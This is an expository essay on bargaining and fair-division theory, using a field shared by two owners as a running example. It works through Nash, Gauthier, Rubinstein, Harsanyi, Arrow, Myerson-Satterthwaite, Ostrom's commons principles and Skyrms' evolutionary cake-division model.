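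Even the starting point for measuring gains matters. You could describe the owners as dividing gains over no agreement, or as dividing the sacrifices needed because they can't both have their ideal. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, points out that Nash's axioms give different results under the two descriptions. He finds that, after each party's maximum gain is rescaled to 1, any solution that doesn't depend on the description must lie between the agreement with the largest total gain and the agreement with the largest equal gains. For the field, the orchard would get between 0 and 2/5 of the years, which includes Nash's 1/4 but excludes a permanent orchard.

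The rules agree in one important case. Suppose the numbers in the table for the field were thousands of dollars, each owner valued every dollar equally, and they could pay each other. Their best plan would be to plant an orchard every year and divide the $12,000. Under Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the egalitarian rule, A would pay B $6,000. The utilitarian rule would also require the orchard but would allow any payment. Much of the conflict between the rules therefore arises because people can't transfer their gains or lack a common scale for them. Money may not provide that scale, since $6,000 can matter much more to a poor owner than to a rich one.

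All four rules also share a limitation. Kıbrıs notes that if two negotiations have the same payoffs and disagreement point, they get the same solution, however different they are in other ways. If B had spent ten years restoring the wetland, or A had promised never to plant trees there, the arbitrator would have to ignore it. Someone who thinks such facts matter will want a method that considers more than payoffs and the disagreement point.

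### Who should concede?

The philosopher David Gauthier took a different approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from rational self-interest. He asked how rational people would behave while bargaining. He supposed that each party begins by claiming the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. A claims 12 and B claims 6. They can't both get what they claim, so at least one must concede.

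Gauthier measured a party's concession as a fraction of what it could have gained. If the orchard gets a share *p*, A gives up (8 − 8*p*)/12 of its possible gain and B gives up *p*. His principle, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement whose largest concession is as small as possible. At *p* = 1/4, A concedes 1/2 and B concedes 1/4. At *p* = 2/5, each concedes 2/5. Gauthier thought A could rationally refuse to give up half, because an agreement exists under which nobody gives up more than 2/5. B could not expect A to concede more than an equally rational B would. For two parties, his principle gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

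A much older argument implies that A should give way instead. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown should make the next concession. Suppose A is holding out for *p* = 2/5 and B for *p* = 1/4. A can accept B's offer and get 6, or insist on getting 7.2. Insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 1.2/7.2 = 1/6. B can accept A's offer and get 3.6, or insist on getting 4.5, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 0.9/4.5 = 1/5. A's limit is lower, so A makes the next concession. In 1956 John Harsanyi showed that this process leads to Nash's solution.

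Zeuthen and Gauthier both treat the parties as equally rational, and neither needs to compare the parties' happiness. They disagree because a concession that is large compared with what a party hoped to get may still be small compared with what it would lose if talks broke down. It isn't clear why rational people must use either measure to decide whose turn it is to concede.

According to Vanderschraaf, Gauthier later endorsed a closely related principle, maximin proportionate gain, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible when each is measured as a fraction of its maximum. The answer for the field is still 2/5, since an owner who concedes 2/5 of the possible gain keeps 3/5. But Gauthier defended the principle with new arguments inspired by Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, which replaces general claims about concessions with a definite procedure.

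### Choosing among equilibria

Specifying a bargaining procedure doesn't always narrow the choice to one split. Suppose each owner writes down the payoff they want, and both get what they asked for if some agreement can provide both payoffs. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every split of the years is then an equilibrium. For example, if B asks for 3, A does best to ask for 8, and if A asks for 8, B does best to ask for 3. The same is true when A asks for 6 and B for 4.5, or when A asks for 10 and B for 1.5.

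Nash's 1953 remedy was to make the bargainers slightly unsure which pairs of demands were possible, so that asking for more always carried some risk of getting nothing. As this uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium payoffs approach the Nash bargaining solution.

In a 1988 book, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to identify a single rational solution for every game, including games with many equilibria. One of their tests, payoff dominance, favours an equilibrium that is better for every player. Another, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. If two players each have two options, you can compare the equilibria by multiplying the amounts each player would lose by departing from each one alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is safer.

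If the owners can write down only *p* = 1/4 or *p* = 2/5 and get nothing when they differ, the product of their gains is 6 × 4.5 = 27 at 1/4 and 7.2 × 3.6 = 25.92 at 2/5. Nash's solution, 1/4, is therefore risk-dominant.

The two tests can conflict. On Myerson's islands, payoff dominance favours mutual friendliness. But an islander who departs from mutual friendliness loses 10, while one who departs from mutual aggression loses 20. Multiplying the two islanders' losses gives 100 for friendliness and 400 for aggression, so risk dominance favours aggression. An islander should be friendly only if the other has more than a 2/3 chance of being friendly. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi's new theory in 1995 dropped that test and relied on risk. His change of mind makes it hard to see the choice between the tests as a plain requirement of rationality.

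Their theory also has trouble with the two diners. Neither restaurant has an advantage in payoff or risk, and the theory must treat players in identical positions alike. It therefore selects the equilibrium in which each diner independently picks a restaurant at random, which is worse for both than always meeting at either restaurant.

### Alternating offers

Rubinstein's 1982 model avoids many of these difficulties by describing the bargaining move by move. A proposes a split, and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, B makes the next proposal after a delay, and they take turns until one of them accepts. Each round of delay makes any agreement worth less to both owners, say 10 percent less.

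Many patterns of behaviour are still equilibria. For example, A could threaten to reject anything below 10, and B's best response would be to give in. But A would not carry out the threat, because if B offered 9.5, A would do better to take it than to wait a round for 10, which would then be worth only 9. Rubinstein considered only equilibria in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out, and found that with two bargainers there is just one.

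In that equilibrium, each owner offers the other exactly what the other could get by waiting. A proposes *p* = 0.29, which gives B 4.26. If B refused, B would propose *p* = 0.21 a round later and get 4.74, but the delay would reduce its value to 4.26, so B accepts A's first offer. Likewise, B's proposal would give A 5.68, which is 90 percent of the 6.32 A gets from proposing.

Each player's payoff under the other's proposal is 0.9 times their payoff under their own, so the product of the payoffs is the same for both proposals. Nash's solution has the largest product, so it lies between them. Shorter delays bring the proposals closer together. With a loss of 1 percent per round, they are 0.254 and 0.246, and as the loss approaches zero, both approach Nash's 1/4.

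This is the best argument for Nash's solution as a prediction, because it doesn't assume that the owners want to maximise a product. But the result depends on the owners being equally patient. If each delay reduces B's payoff by twice the percentage it reduces A's, the offers approach *p* = 1/2 as the delays get shorter. The more patient owner may well do better in a negotiation, but an arbitrator might not want to give B less for being impatient.

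The number of bargainers also matters. Vanderschraaf reports that in a three-agent version described by Martin Osborne and Rubinstein, bargaining can lead to any outcome on the Pareto frontier. He also cites Eric van Damme, Selten and Eyal Winter, who studied bargaining over money that has a smallest unit, such as a cent. They found that any division can be an equilibrium if offers follow one another quickly enough, because the gain from waiting can be smaller than a cent.

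Changing the negotiating procedure can also change which bargaining solution results. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys attempts to derive bargaining solutions from explicit procedures. In one study of alternating offers, small losses from disagreement lead to Nash's solution and large losses to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In another model, bargainers who cannot revise their claims reach Nash's solution, while those who can revise all of them reach Kalai and Smorodinsky's. P. Jean-Jacques Herings and Arkadi Predtetchinski found a procedure whose outcomes don't approach any known bargaining solution.

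Someone designing a negotiation can use this variety to choose a procedure that suits the purpose, but it is a problem for anyone trying to show that rationality alone favours one split. The owners may disagree about the procedure for the same reason they disagree about the field. A will prefer negotiation rules that lead to 2/5, and B will prefer rules that lead to 1/4.

### Does rationality require symmetry?

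The rules also depend on treating the parties alike. Nash said that his symmetry axiom expresses "equality of bargaining skill", which he assumed in addition to both bargainers being highly rational. Kıbrıs explains that without symmetry, Nash's other axioms allow a family of weighted rules. These raise each party's gain to an exponent that represents its bargaining power, then multiply the results.

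For the field, let *w* be A's weight and 1 − *w* be B's. If *w* is 1/2, the orchard gets 1/4 of the years, as in Nash's solution. If *w* is 2/3, it gets half. As *w* rises from 1/3 to 1, the orchard's share rises from 0 to 1, so every split on the Pareto frontier is the solution for some weight. Without symmetry, Nash's other axioms therefore don't help the owners choose among the splits that unanimity left open.

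The philosopher John Thrasher argued in 2014 that this is fatal to the best-known bargaining theories of justice, both Gauthier's and those that use Nash's solution. These theories are meant to show that the rules of justice follow from a rational bargain. But they need symmetry to get a unique answer, and Thrasher holds that symmetry is a substantive constraint that rationality doesn't imply. Vanderschraaf calls this a fine critique. He also objects more broadly to trying to solve bargaining problems by rational choice alone, which he thinks assumes the agents know too much and still produces disappointing results.

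The objection is older than these theories of justice. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1959), Schelling argued against building symmetry into the solution. He also doubted that bargaining without moves, as Nash and others had analysed it, existed at all, because they had not defined "agreement". Real bargainers make offers, give signals and commit themselves, and any of these can lead both sides to expect an unequal division.

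Suppose two equally rational people are dividing $100 and both expect a 70–30 split, perhaps because the last pair divided it that way. Neither can gain by asking for more, and neither has made a mistake. Their rationality doesn't favour giving the larger share to either of them, but rationality doesn't favour driving on the left either, and rational drivers still do it. Equal rationality explains why an outsider can't predict who will get more, but it doesn't require the two to split the money equally.

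Defenders of symmetry can reply that any reason for an unequal split, such as one party's greater patience or better fallback, belongs in the description of the problem. If the parties are still in the same position once the description is complete, there is no reason to favour either. This is a good argument for an arbitrator to divide equally. But it doesn't show that bargainers who have settled on 70–30 are irrational, since each expects the other to stick to that split and so has a reason to do the same.

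Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, defends deriving morality from rationality against the charge that it relies on hidden moral assumptions. She asks what a group of rational agents would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise society, and she derives symmetry without moral premises. If the derivation succeeds, it answers Thrasher for such a hypothetical agreement. Two owners in an actual negotiation could still ask why they should accept what hypothetical bargainers would choose, especially if one of them expects to do better by holding out.

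Treutlein makes the weaker claim that the plausible axioms behind Nash's solution could make it a focal point for agents who cannot talk to each other. This argument doesn't require the solution to be uniquely rational, but it works only if the agents know of the solution and expect each other to know of it.

### Threats and fallbacks

All these arguments start from a disagreement point, and changing that point can affect the outcome more than changing the rule. Suppose B can lease a neighbouring marsh if the talks fail, which would be worth 3 to B. Nash's rule now maximises (4 + 8*p*)(3 − 6*p*) = 12 − 48*p*². The orchard's share falls from 1/4 to 0, and B's payoff rises from 4.5 to 6, even though B never leases the marsh. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the orchard's share falls from 2/5 to 1/6.

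Rewarding B for having an alternative may seem reasonable, but rewarding a better fallback that comes from force seems less so. If A can seize the field and get 10 while B gets 0, Nash's rule assigns 7/8 of the years to the orchard, leaving B with 0.75.

A party can also improve its position by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose A threatens to damage B's other land if they don't agree, which would lower A's payoff by 2 and B's by 6. Nash's rule then measures gains from −2 and −6. The orchard's share rises to 5/8, and the payoffs become 9 for A and 2.25 for B. A gains 3 from the threat without having to carry it out.

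Nash excluded such cases in 1950 by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In 1953 he dealt with them by adding an earlier stage, in which each party chooses a threat that will take effect if bargaining fails. The threats determine the disagreement point, and his solution divides the gains measured from that point. Serrano credits Dilip Abreu and David Pearce's 2015 work with a more complete analysis of this game.

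Treutlein shows that bargaining from these threats can leave a party worse off than in an equilibrium without any cooperation. That party gains only in comparison with the threat, which is a serious problem for calling the solution mutually beneficial. Treutlein also considers the non-cooperative equilibrium as the disagreement point, but finds problems with it when there are more than two agents. Cooperation between two of them can harm a third, and sometimes every division that makes everyone better off than in this equilibrium gives some group a reason to break away. Treutlein leaves the right choice of disagreement point open.

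Gauthier answered by excluding advantages that people gain by making others worse off. Under his proviso, A must bargain from the position A would have had without seizing the field or threatening B's land. He argued that this restriction is rational as well as fair. People who willingly keep agreements made under coercion encourage others to coerce them, so B has good reason not to keep such an agreement. A would then have to keep spending resources to enforce it.

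This gives A a reason to avoid threats when B can resist and enforcement takes a lot of effort. The reason is weaker when A can easily take the field every year. In *Gauthier and Nash*, Binmore aims to defend an egalitarian conclusion for agents constrained only by rational self-interest, and he opens with a motto about studying power as it is, not as one would wish it to be. If that is the right starting point, a theory of rational bargaining must count A's power, and a weak B will usually get less. Gauthier's proviso protects B by excluding some of that power, but an A strong enough to ignore B's resistance can ask why self-interest requires excluding it.

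Harsanyi, a major contributor to the theory of rational bargaining, did not think it was the right tool for analysing fair division. According to Vanderschraaf, he thought moral judgement required comparing people's gains but doubted that such comparisons should play a direct role in solving a bargaining problem. On his view, an arbitrator deciding what A and B ought to do with the field should not start from what each could force the other to accept.

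## What does a given goal require of a solution?

Suppose A and B tell the arbitrator that they want frogs to breed in the field in at least half of all years, instead of asking which split rationality requires. Frogs breed there only in wetland years, so the orchard can have at most half the years. This is a claim about goal-relative rightness, and even someone who doesn't share the goal could check it.

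Some philosophers think that every judgement about what is good, or what people ought to do, depends on a goal. If so, one plan for the field can be better than another only for achieving some goal.

### "Should" and "good" as claims about goals

Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell you how to get something you want, from categorical imperatives, which apply regardless of what you want. Philosophers have usually taken moral judgements to be categorical. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot argued that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical than the rules of etiquette do.

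Foot argued that a rule can apply to someone whatever he wants without giving him a reason to follow it. The rule that a formal invitation should get a formal answer applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense, and nobody concludes that he has a reason to follow it. Moral judgments also apply whatever someone wants. You would take back your advice that a traveller should catch a certain train if you learned that he wasn't going home, as you had thought, but you wouldn't take back "you shouldn't rob her" on learning that he wants the money. Because etiquette works in the same way, this difference doesn't establish that morality gives everyone reasons to act. In Foot's view, a man who sees no reason to be moral is guilty of "villainy" but not of inconsistency, and he is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes.

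Foot noted that a hypothetical imperative can depend on aims that a group shares. "We should keep the field wet in half the years" holds for A and B as long as they both want the frogs. If they stop wanting them, it needs a different justification. She thought a morality could rest on shared aims, with people as volunteers fighting together for liberty and justice. The people of Leningrad held out against a siege because enough of them stayed loyal to the city, and Foot saw no sign that it troubled them to depend only on that loyalty.

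Foot agreed that someone who doesn't care about justice morally ought to care, but denied that this gives the person a reason to start caring. She later changed her mind about reasons. A forum post, *Furthering Philippa Foot*, quotes her saying that in 1972 she had taken for granted that reasons must be based on an agent's desires. Without that assumption, A could have a reason to protect the wetland even if nothing A wants depends on it.

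In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), the philosopher Stephen Finlay extended the idea from moral rules to the meanings of words. According to Alex Gregory's 2015 review, Finlay thinks that to call something good is to say that it makes some outcome more likely. Saying that the owners ought to dig a pond means roughly that if the frogs breed, the owners probably dug one. Finlay calls the outcome an "end", but nobody has to want it. For example, damp air is good for producing rust even if nobody wants rust.

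Speakers often leave their goal unstated, and listeners infer it from the conversation. When A says the orchard is better and B says the wetland is better, both can be right, since A means better for fruit and B means better for wildlife. The owners still disagree about what to do, but they may not disagree about any fact.

This seems to leave out what B means by calling the wetland good for its own sake. Finlay answers that a thing is good for its own sake if it is good for bringing itself about. That is trivially true of everything, so calling something good for its own sake is useful only for pressing other people to change their goals. *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (Coffey, 2014) also holds that goodness is always a relation to some goal, but it denies that a thing can be good relative to itself and concludes that nothing is good for its own sake.

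Gregory objects that Finlay explains moral talk better than moral thought. Someone who thinks hard in private and changes her mind about how to live isn't pressing anyone to do anything. B could likewise wonder alone whether the wetland matters more than fruit, and that question would not seem to be about what makes an outcome more likely.

Even if Finlay is right about what the words mean, the owners still have to choose an end. They could call fruit a bad goal, but this would only mean that pursuing fruit makes some further outcome less likely, and they would then have to choose whether to care about that outcome. Some philosophers try to stop this regress by arguing that morality has a function. Unless such an argument succeeds, we can work out much of what follows from a goal but not which goal to start from.

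### Turning a goal into conditions

Restating a goal as conditions that a plan must meet helps show what follows from it. Suppose the owners want a split that gives A at least 6 and B at least 3. If *p* is again the orchard's share of the years, A gets 4 + 8*p* and B gets 6 − 6*p*. A gets at least 6 when *p* is at least 1/4, and B gets at least 3 when *p* is at most 1/2, so any share from 1/4 to 1/2 meets the goal. If A must also get no more than twice what B gets, the upper limit falls to 2/5.

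If the owners raise B's minimum to 4.5, only *p* = 1/4 meets all the conditions. If they raise it to 5, no split does, and they have to relax at least one condition. So a goal can allow a range of solutions, just one or none, and you often can't tell which without doing the calculation.

A goal can also have requirements that nobody had in mind when choosing it. If A and B want both ditches cleared year after year, for instance, their plan will fail unless they are patient enough for the threat of retaliation to deter them, though neither owner would list patience among their aims.

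### Harsanyi's theorem

"Do whatever is best for the two of us overall" sounds too vague to impose any conditions. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that, with three plausible assumptions, it imposes a precise mathematical form. The assumptions concern lotteries as well as certain outcomes, and they use expected utility theory. Under this theory, we can give each outcome a number so that one lottery is better than another exactly when its average number, weighted by the probabilities, is higher. In the version given by Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the assumptions are:

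1. What is better or worse for each person follows expected utility theory.
2. What is better or worse overall follows it too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi concluded that we can rank lotteries overall by multiplying each person's utility by a fixed weight and adding the results. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people dividing fruit, and its reasoning also works for the field.

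Let the overall value of an unused field be 0. The wetland is worth 4 to A and 6 to B, and the fenced reserve is worth 0 to A and 6 to B. We also need a plan worth 4 to A and 0 to B, such as a "small orchard" plan that plants an orchard in one year out of three and leaves the field unused in the others.

1. Compare two coin tosses. One gives the wetland on heads and an unused field on tails. The other gives the small orchard on heads and the reserve on tails. Under both, A has an even chance of 4 or 0 and B has an even chance of 6 or 0. The tosses are equally good for each owner, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall.
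2. By the second assumption, the overall value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes. The wetland and the unused field must therefore have the same total value as the small orchard and the reserve. The unused field counts for 0, so the wetland's value equals the small orchard's plus the reserve's.
3. For A, the small orchard is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of a full orchard, and B gets 0 either way. So its overall value is a third of the full orchard's.
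4. Write the full orchard's overall value as 12 times some weight *a*, and the reserve's as 6 times some weight *b*. The wetland's overall value is then 4*a* + 6*b*, which is A's payoff times *a* plus B's payoff times *b*.

The same steps work for other plans and for more people. The addition comes from how probabilities combine, because the coin tosses let us exchange two benefits that arrive together for two that arrive separately.

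The assumptions don't determine the weights, so two arbitrators could accept everything Harsanyi proved and still give the owners opposite advice. If A's weight is 3 and B's is 4, a split has an overall value of 3(4 + 8*p*) + 4(6 − 6*p*) = 36, whatever *p* is, so every split of the years between orchard and wetland is equally good. If A's weight is slightly higher, a permanent orchard is best, and if it is slightly lower, a permanent wetland is best.

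Choosing the weights requires an interpersonal comparison, as Harsanyi's second argument makes explicit. He imagined an observer who is equally likely to turn out to be any member of the society, and who therefore counts everyone's interests equally. The observer still has to judge how being A with an orchard compares with being B with a wetland. John Rawls thought that, even with this comparison made, someone so ignorant of their own position would protect the worst-off person instead of maximising the average. If the numbers for the field were on a common scale, Harsanyi's observer would choose a permanent orchard, while Rawls's would give the orchard one year in seven.

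Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but his numbers represent how people rank lotteries. A's 4 for the wetland and 12 for the orchard mean only that a guaranteed wetland is as good for A as a one-in-three chance of an orchard. If that reflects the disadvantage of bearing risk, A's well-being might be 16 with the wetland and 144 with the orchard, and each utility would be the square root of the well-being. Adding utilities would then not be adding well-being. Weymark (2005) says in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that the objection depends on the claim that this kind of utility theory provides only an ordering, whereas utilitarians need to compare the sizes of gains.

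Greaves replies that before decision theory, talk of well-being was too vague to settle whether one gain was three times another or nine times. Harsanyi offered one way to make it precise, so in her view the dispute is mostly about what "well-being" means. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead answer Sen by adding assumptions that give the theorem's conclusion a utilitarian meaning. Sen's objection is strongest when the arbitrator's goal is something we can measure without asking about lotteries, such as years of healthy life, because nothing guarantees that Harsanyi's numbers will follow it.

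Others reject Harsanyi's assumptions. If the orchard and the wetland are equally good overall, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin to choose between them is no better than imposing one, yet many people would think the coin toss fairer. The third assumption also applies to agreements that depend on mistakes, such as the one between the two duellists who each expect to win. People who share these doubts have a different goal from Harsanyi's, and that goal will lead to a different form.

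### Goals that nobody can meet

Harsanyi's method uses information about how strongly people want things. Suppose instead that the arbitrator knows only each person's order of preference, and that a third owner, C, joins A and B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Orchard | Wetland | Reserve |
| Middle | Wetland | Reserve | Orchard |
| Worst | Reserve | Orchard | Wetland |

A and C prefer the orchard to the wetland, A and B prefer the wetland to the reserve, and B and C prefer the reserve to the orchard. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, so whichever plan the owners adopt, two of them will prefer another.

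In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must turn any combination of individual orderings into one consistent group ordering. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ordering must agree. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate every result.

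Giving plans points for each place in a person's ranking, for example, avoids circles but breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose first place earns 2 points and second place 1. Three people rank the plans orchard, wetland, reserve, and two rank them wetland, reserve, orchard. The wetland wins with 7 points to the orchard's 6. If those two people move the reserve to last place, the orchard wins with 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the orchard is better than the wetland.

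Arrow required the rule to handle every possible combination of preferences, but real groups may not need a rule that does. Suppose the only issue is the orchard's share of the years, and each person prefers shares closer to their own favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then has a stable winner, the middle person's favourite. If the owners' favourites are 0, 1/4 and 1, a share of 1/4 beats every other share. So whether a set of demands is impossible to meet can depend on what the people concerned want.

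Private information creates another kind of impossibility. Suppose a seller has something a buyer might want, and each knows only what it is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, looked for a trading scheme that would meet three conditions:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
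- Nobody outside has to put in money.

They proved that no scheme can do this when the ranges of possible values overlap and the traders could have any value within their range. The proof covers every set of bargaining rules, including those that lead people to bluff. For any such rules, you could instead ask the traders for their true values and bluff on their behalf. They would have no reason to lie to you, so it is enough to study schemes in which each trader does best by being honest.

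Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3, so perfect trading would produce an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A broker could achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither trader's report would affect their own price, so neither would gain by lying. But the broker would lose the whole gap on every sale. Including the times when no sale happens, the average loss would be 1/6, the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme that achieves perfect trading can work with a smaller subsidy.

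Without a subsidy, the best result comes from a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied. The traders name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 1/4 plus two-thirds of their value, and the buyer offers 1/12 plus two-thirds of theirs. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have helped both.

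The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and the average gap when they trade is 1/2, so the average gain is 9/64. That is about 84 percent of the possible 1/6, and no other scheme does better on average if both traders must be willing to take part without a subsidy. So even when no solution can fully meet a goal, we can sometimes work out how close the best one comes.

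The obstacle can disappear in other settings. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade between them. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes that several economists have shown that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

### Conditions for sharing a resource

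The mathematical results hold for any agents who fit the assumptions, but real communities are harder to model. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water, where whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Until the 1980s, many scholars thought that users could not organise themselves to protect such a resource, and recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected cases of communities that had done so, some over long periods, and asked which rules worked best.

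In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom proposed eight general "design principles" for long-lasting systems of managing shared resources, after finding no specific rules that those systems had in common. One principle is graduated sanctions, meaning that penalties for breaking the rules should depend on how serious the offence is. A community can apply this principle with fines or other penalties.

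Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies that had evaluated the principles, directly or indirectly. They scored each study from 1 (strong evidence against the principles) to 5 (strong support), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from studies that reported no field evidence.

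Cox and colleagues also took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each community had succeeded in looking after its resource over the long term. Most cases lacked information about some of the principles, so each row of the table covers only the cases with enough detail, which range from 22 to 63 per row. They split three of the principles in two, which makes eleven conditions.

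| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules about use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
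| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties are graduated | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments don't challenge users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Smaller organisations work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

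For every condition, success was more common when it held. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level for all but the last condition, which narrowly missed it. No condition guaranteed success, and for ten of the eleven, at least one case succeeded without it. Cox and colleagues therefore treat the principles as making success more likely, not as strict requirements.

Two forests in Nepal show how monitoring can matter. In one, households paid and supervised two guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. A guard who answers to the people who need the forest has more reason to do the job well. This explanation doesn't depend on any belief specific to Nepal. Monitoring also mattered for farmers in Peru, who irrigated one section of land at a time. This saved water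 and made it easy to see who was taking more than their share.

The cases come from several continents and include forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, with similar average support in each group. This is reasonable evidence that keeping a shared resource productive requires some of the same conditions in very different cultures. It is weaker evidence of how much each condition contributes.

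One possible source of bias is how the studies were chosen. Cox and colleagues searched academic databases, journals and the library of the Indiana centre where Ostrom worked, then followed references from one study to the next. Researchers may never have studied communities that gave up early, and those who admired the principles may have been more likely to write about places that fitted them. In most cases the same author judged both whether a condition held and whether the community had succeeded, so an author who already believed in the principles could have seen what they expected.

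It is also hard to tell what caused what. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The study suggests that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble, which would make guards look less useful than they are. The principles could also look more useful than they are. People who trust and depend on each other may find it easier to agree on rules, hire monitors and protect the forest, so the principles could be partly a sign of a healthy community. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend time reaching a consensus rather than impose penalties, and the village that managed its water best also worked together on many other things.

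Brooks, Waylen and Borgerhoff Mulder (2012) report in *How national context, project design, and local community characteristics influence success* that conservation projects run with local communities don't succeed consistently. They also criticize studies of such projects for typically covering only one kind of resource, a limited region or a single outcome. Their subject is wider than Ostrom's principles, so their findings don't refute her, but they are a reason not to expect that meeting a list of conditions will guarantee success. Cox and colleagues similarly could not say whether principles drawn from villages would work for a problem involving many countries.

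The condition about proportional benefits matters most for agents with different goals, because it resembles a standard of fairness. Only 22 cases bear on it, but the difference is large. In the Peruvian irrigation system of Huayncotas, each farmer contributes to maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate. Farmers in the Taos Valley of New Mexico receive water in proportion to their land when there is plenty, but in a drought they change the rule so that everyone gets enough to survive. Both rules can keep the canals working, so people who want a lasting system could choose to share by contribution or by need.

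The goal doesn't determine who should be a member either. In many coastal communities, the main way to prevent overfishing is to keep outsiders away. Someone turned away from the fishing ground can accept that the rule protects the fish and still ask why the people already fishing there should be the ones who stay.

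## Do evolution and learning lead to the same solution every time?

People often share things without an arbitrator or a theory of bargaining, by copying whoever did well or repeating what worked last time. If this trial and error led to the same arrangement from every starting point, that would be some reason to consider the arrangement special, even though nobody has singled one out by arguing from rationality.

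Evolutionary game theory studies such processes. It began in biology, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains, "evolution" here can also mean changes in beliefs and norms over time. The agents in these models don't need to be very rational. They only have to be more likely to abandon a strategy that works badly than one that works well.

### Dividing a cake

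The philosopher Brian Skyrms used such a model to explain why people who find a cake tend to split it equally. Two people each write down a demand, as the owners did earlier, and each gets what they demanded only if the cake is big enough for both demands. The simplest version allows three demands, and the table shows what you would get.

| You demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
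|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In one model, people in a large population pair off at random, and each person's demand never changes. Each generation, a rule called the replicator dynamics multiplies each demand's share of the population by that demand's average payoff and divides the result by the average payoff of the whole population.

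Suppose the three demands start out equally common. Modest people, who demand 1/3, always get it. People who demand half get it two times in three, so they also average 1/3. Greedy people, who demand 2/3, get it one time in three and average only 2/9. In the next generation, 3/8 of the population is modest, 3/8 demands half and 1/4 is greedy. People who demand half now average the most, because they meet fewer greedy people, and they eventually take over.

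Now suppose that 45 percent are modest, 45 percent are greedy and only 10 percent demand half. Someone who demands half gets 0.275 of a cake on average, less than a modest or greedy person gets, so that strategy dies out. The population settles into an even mix of greedy and modest people, who each average 1/3 of a cake. A pair therefore averages 2/3 of a cake. The other 1/3 is wasted, 1/4 because two greedy people sometimes meet and get nothing, and 1/12 because two modest people sometimes meet and leave a third of the cake unclaimed.

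An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) estimated the basins for a similar game with ten dimes by running it from 100,000 random starting points.

| Where the population ended up | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8,801 |
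| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 38 |

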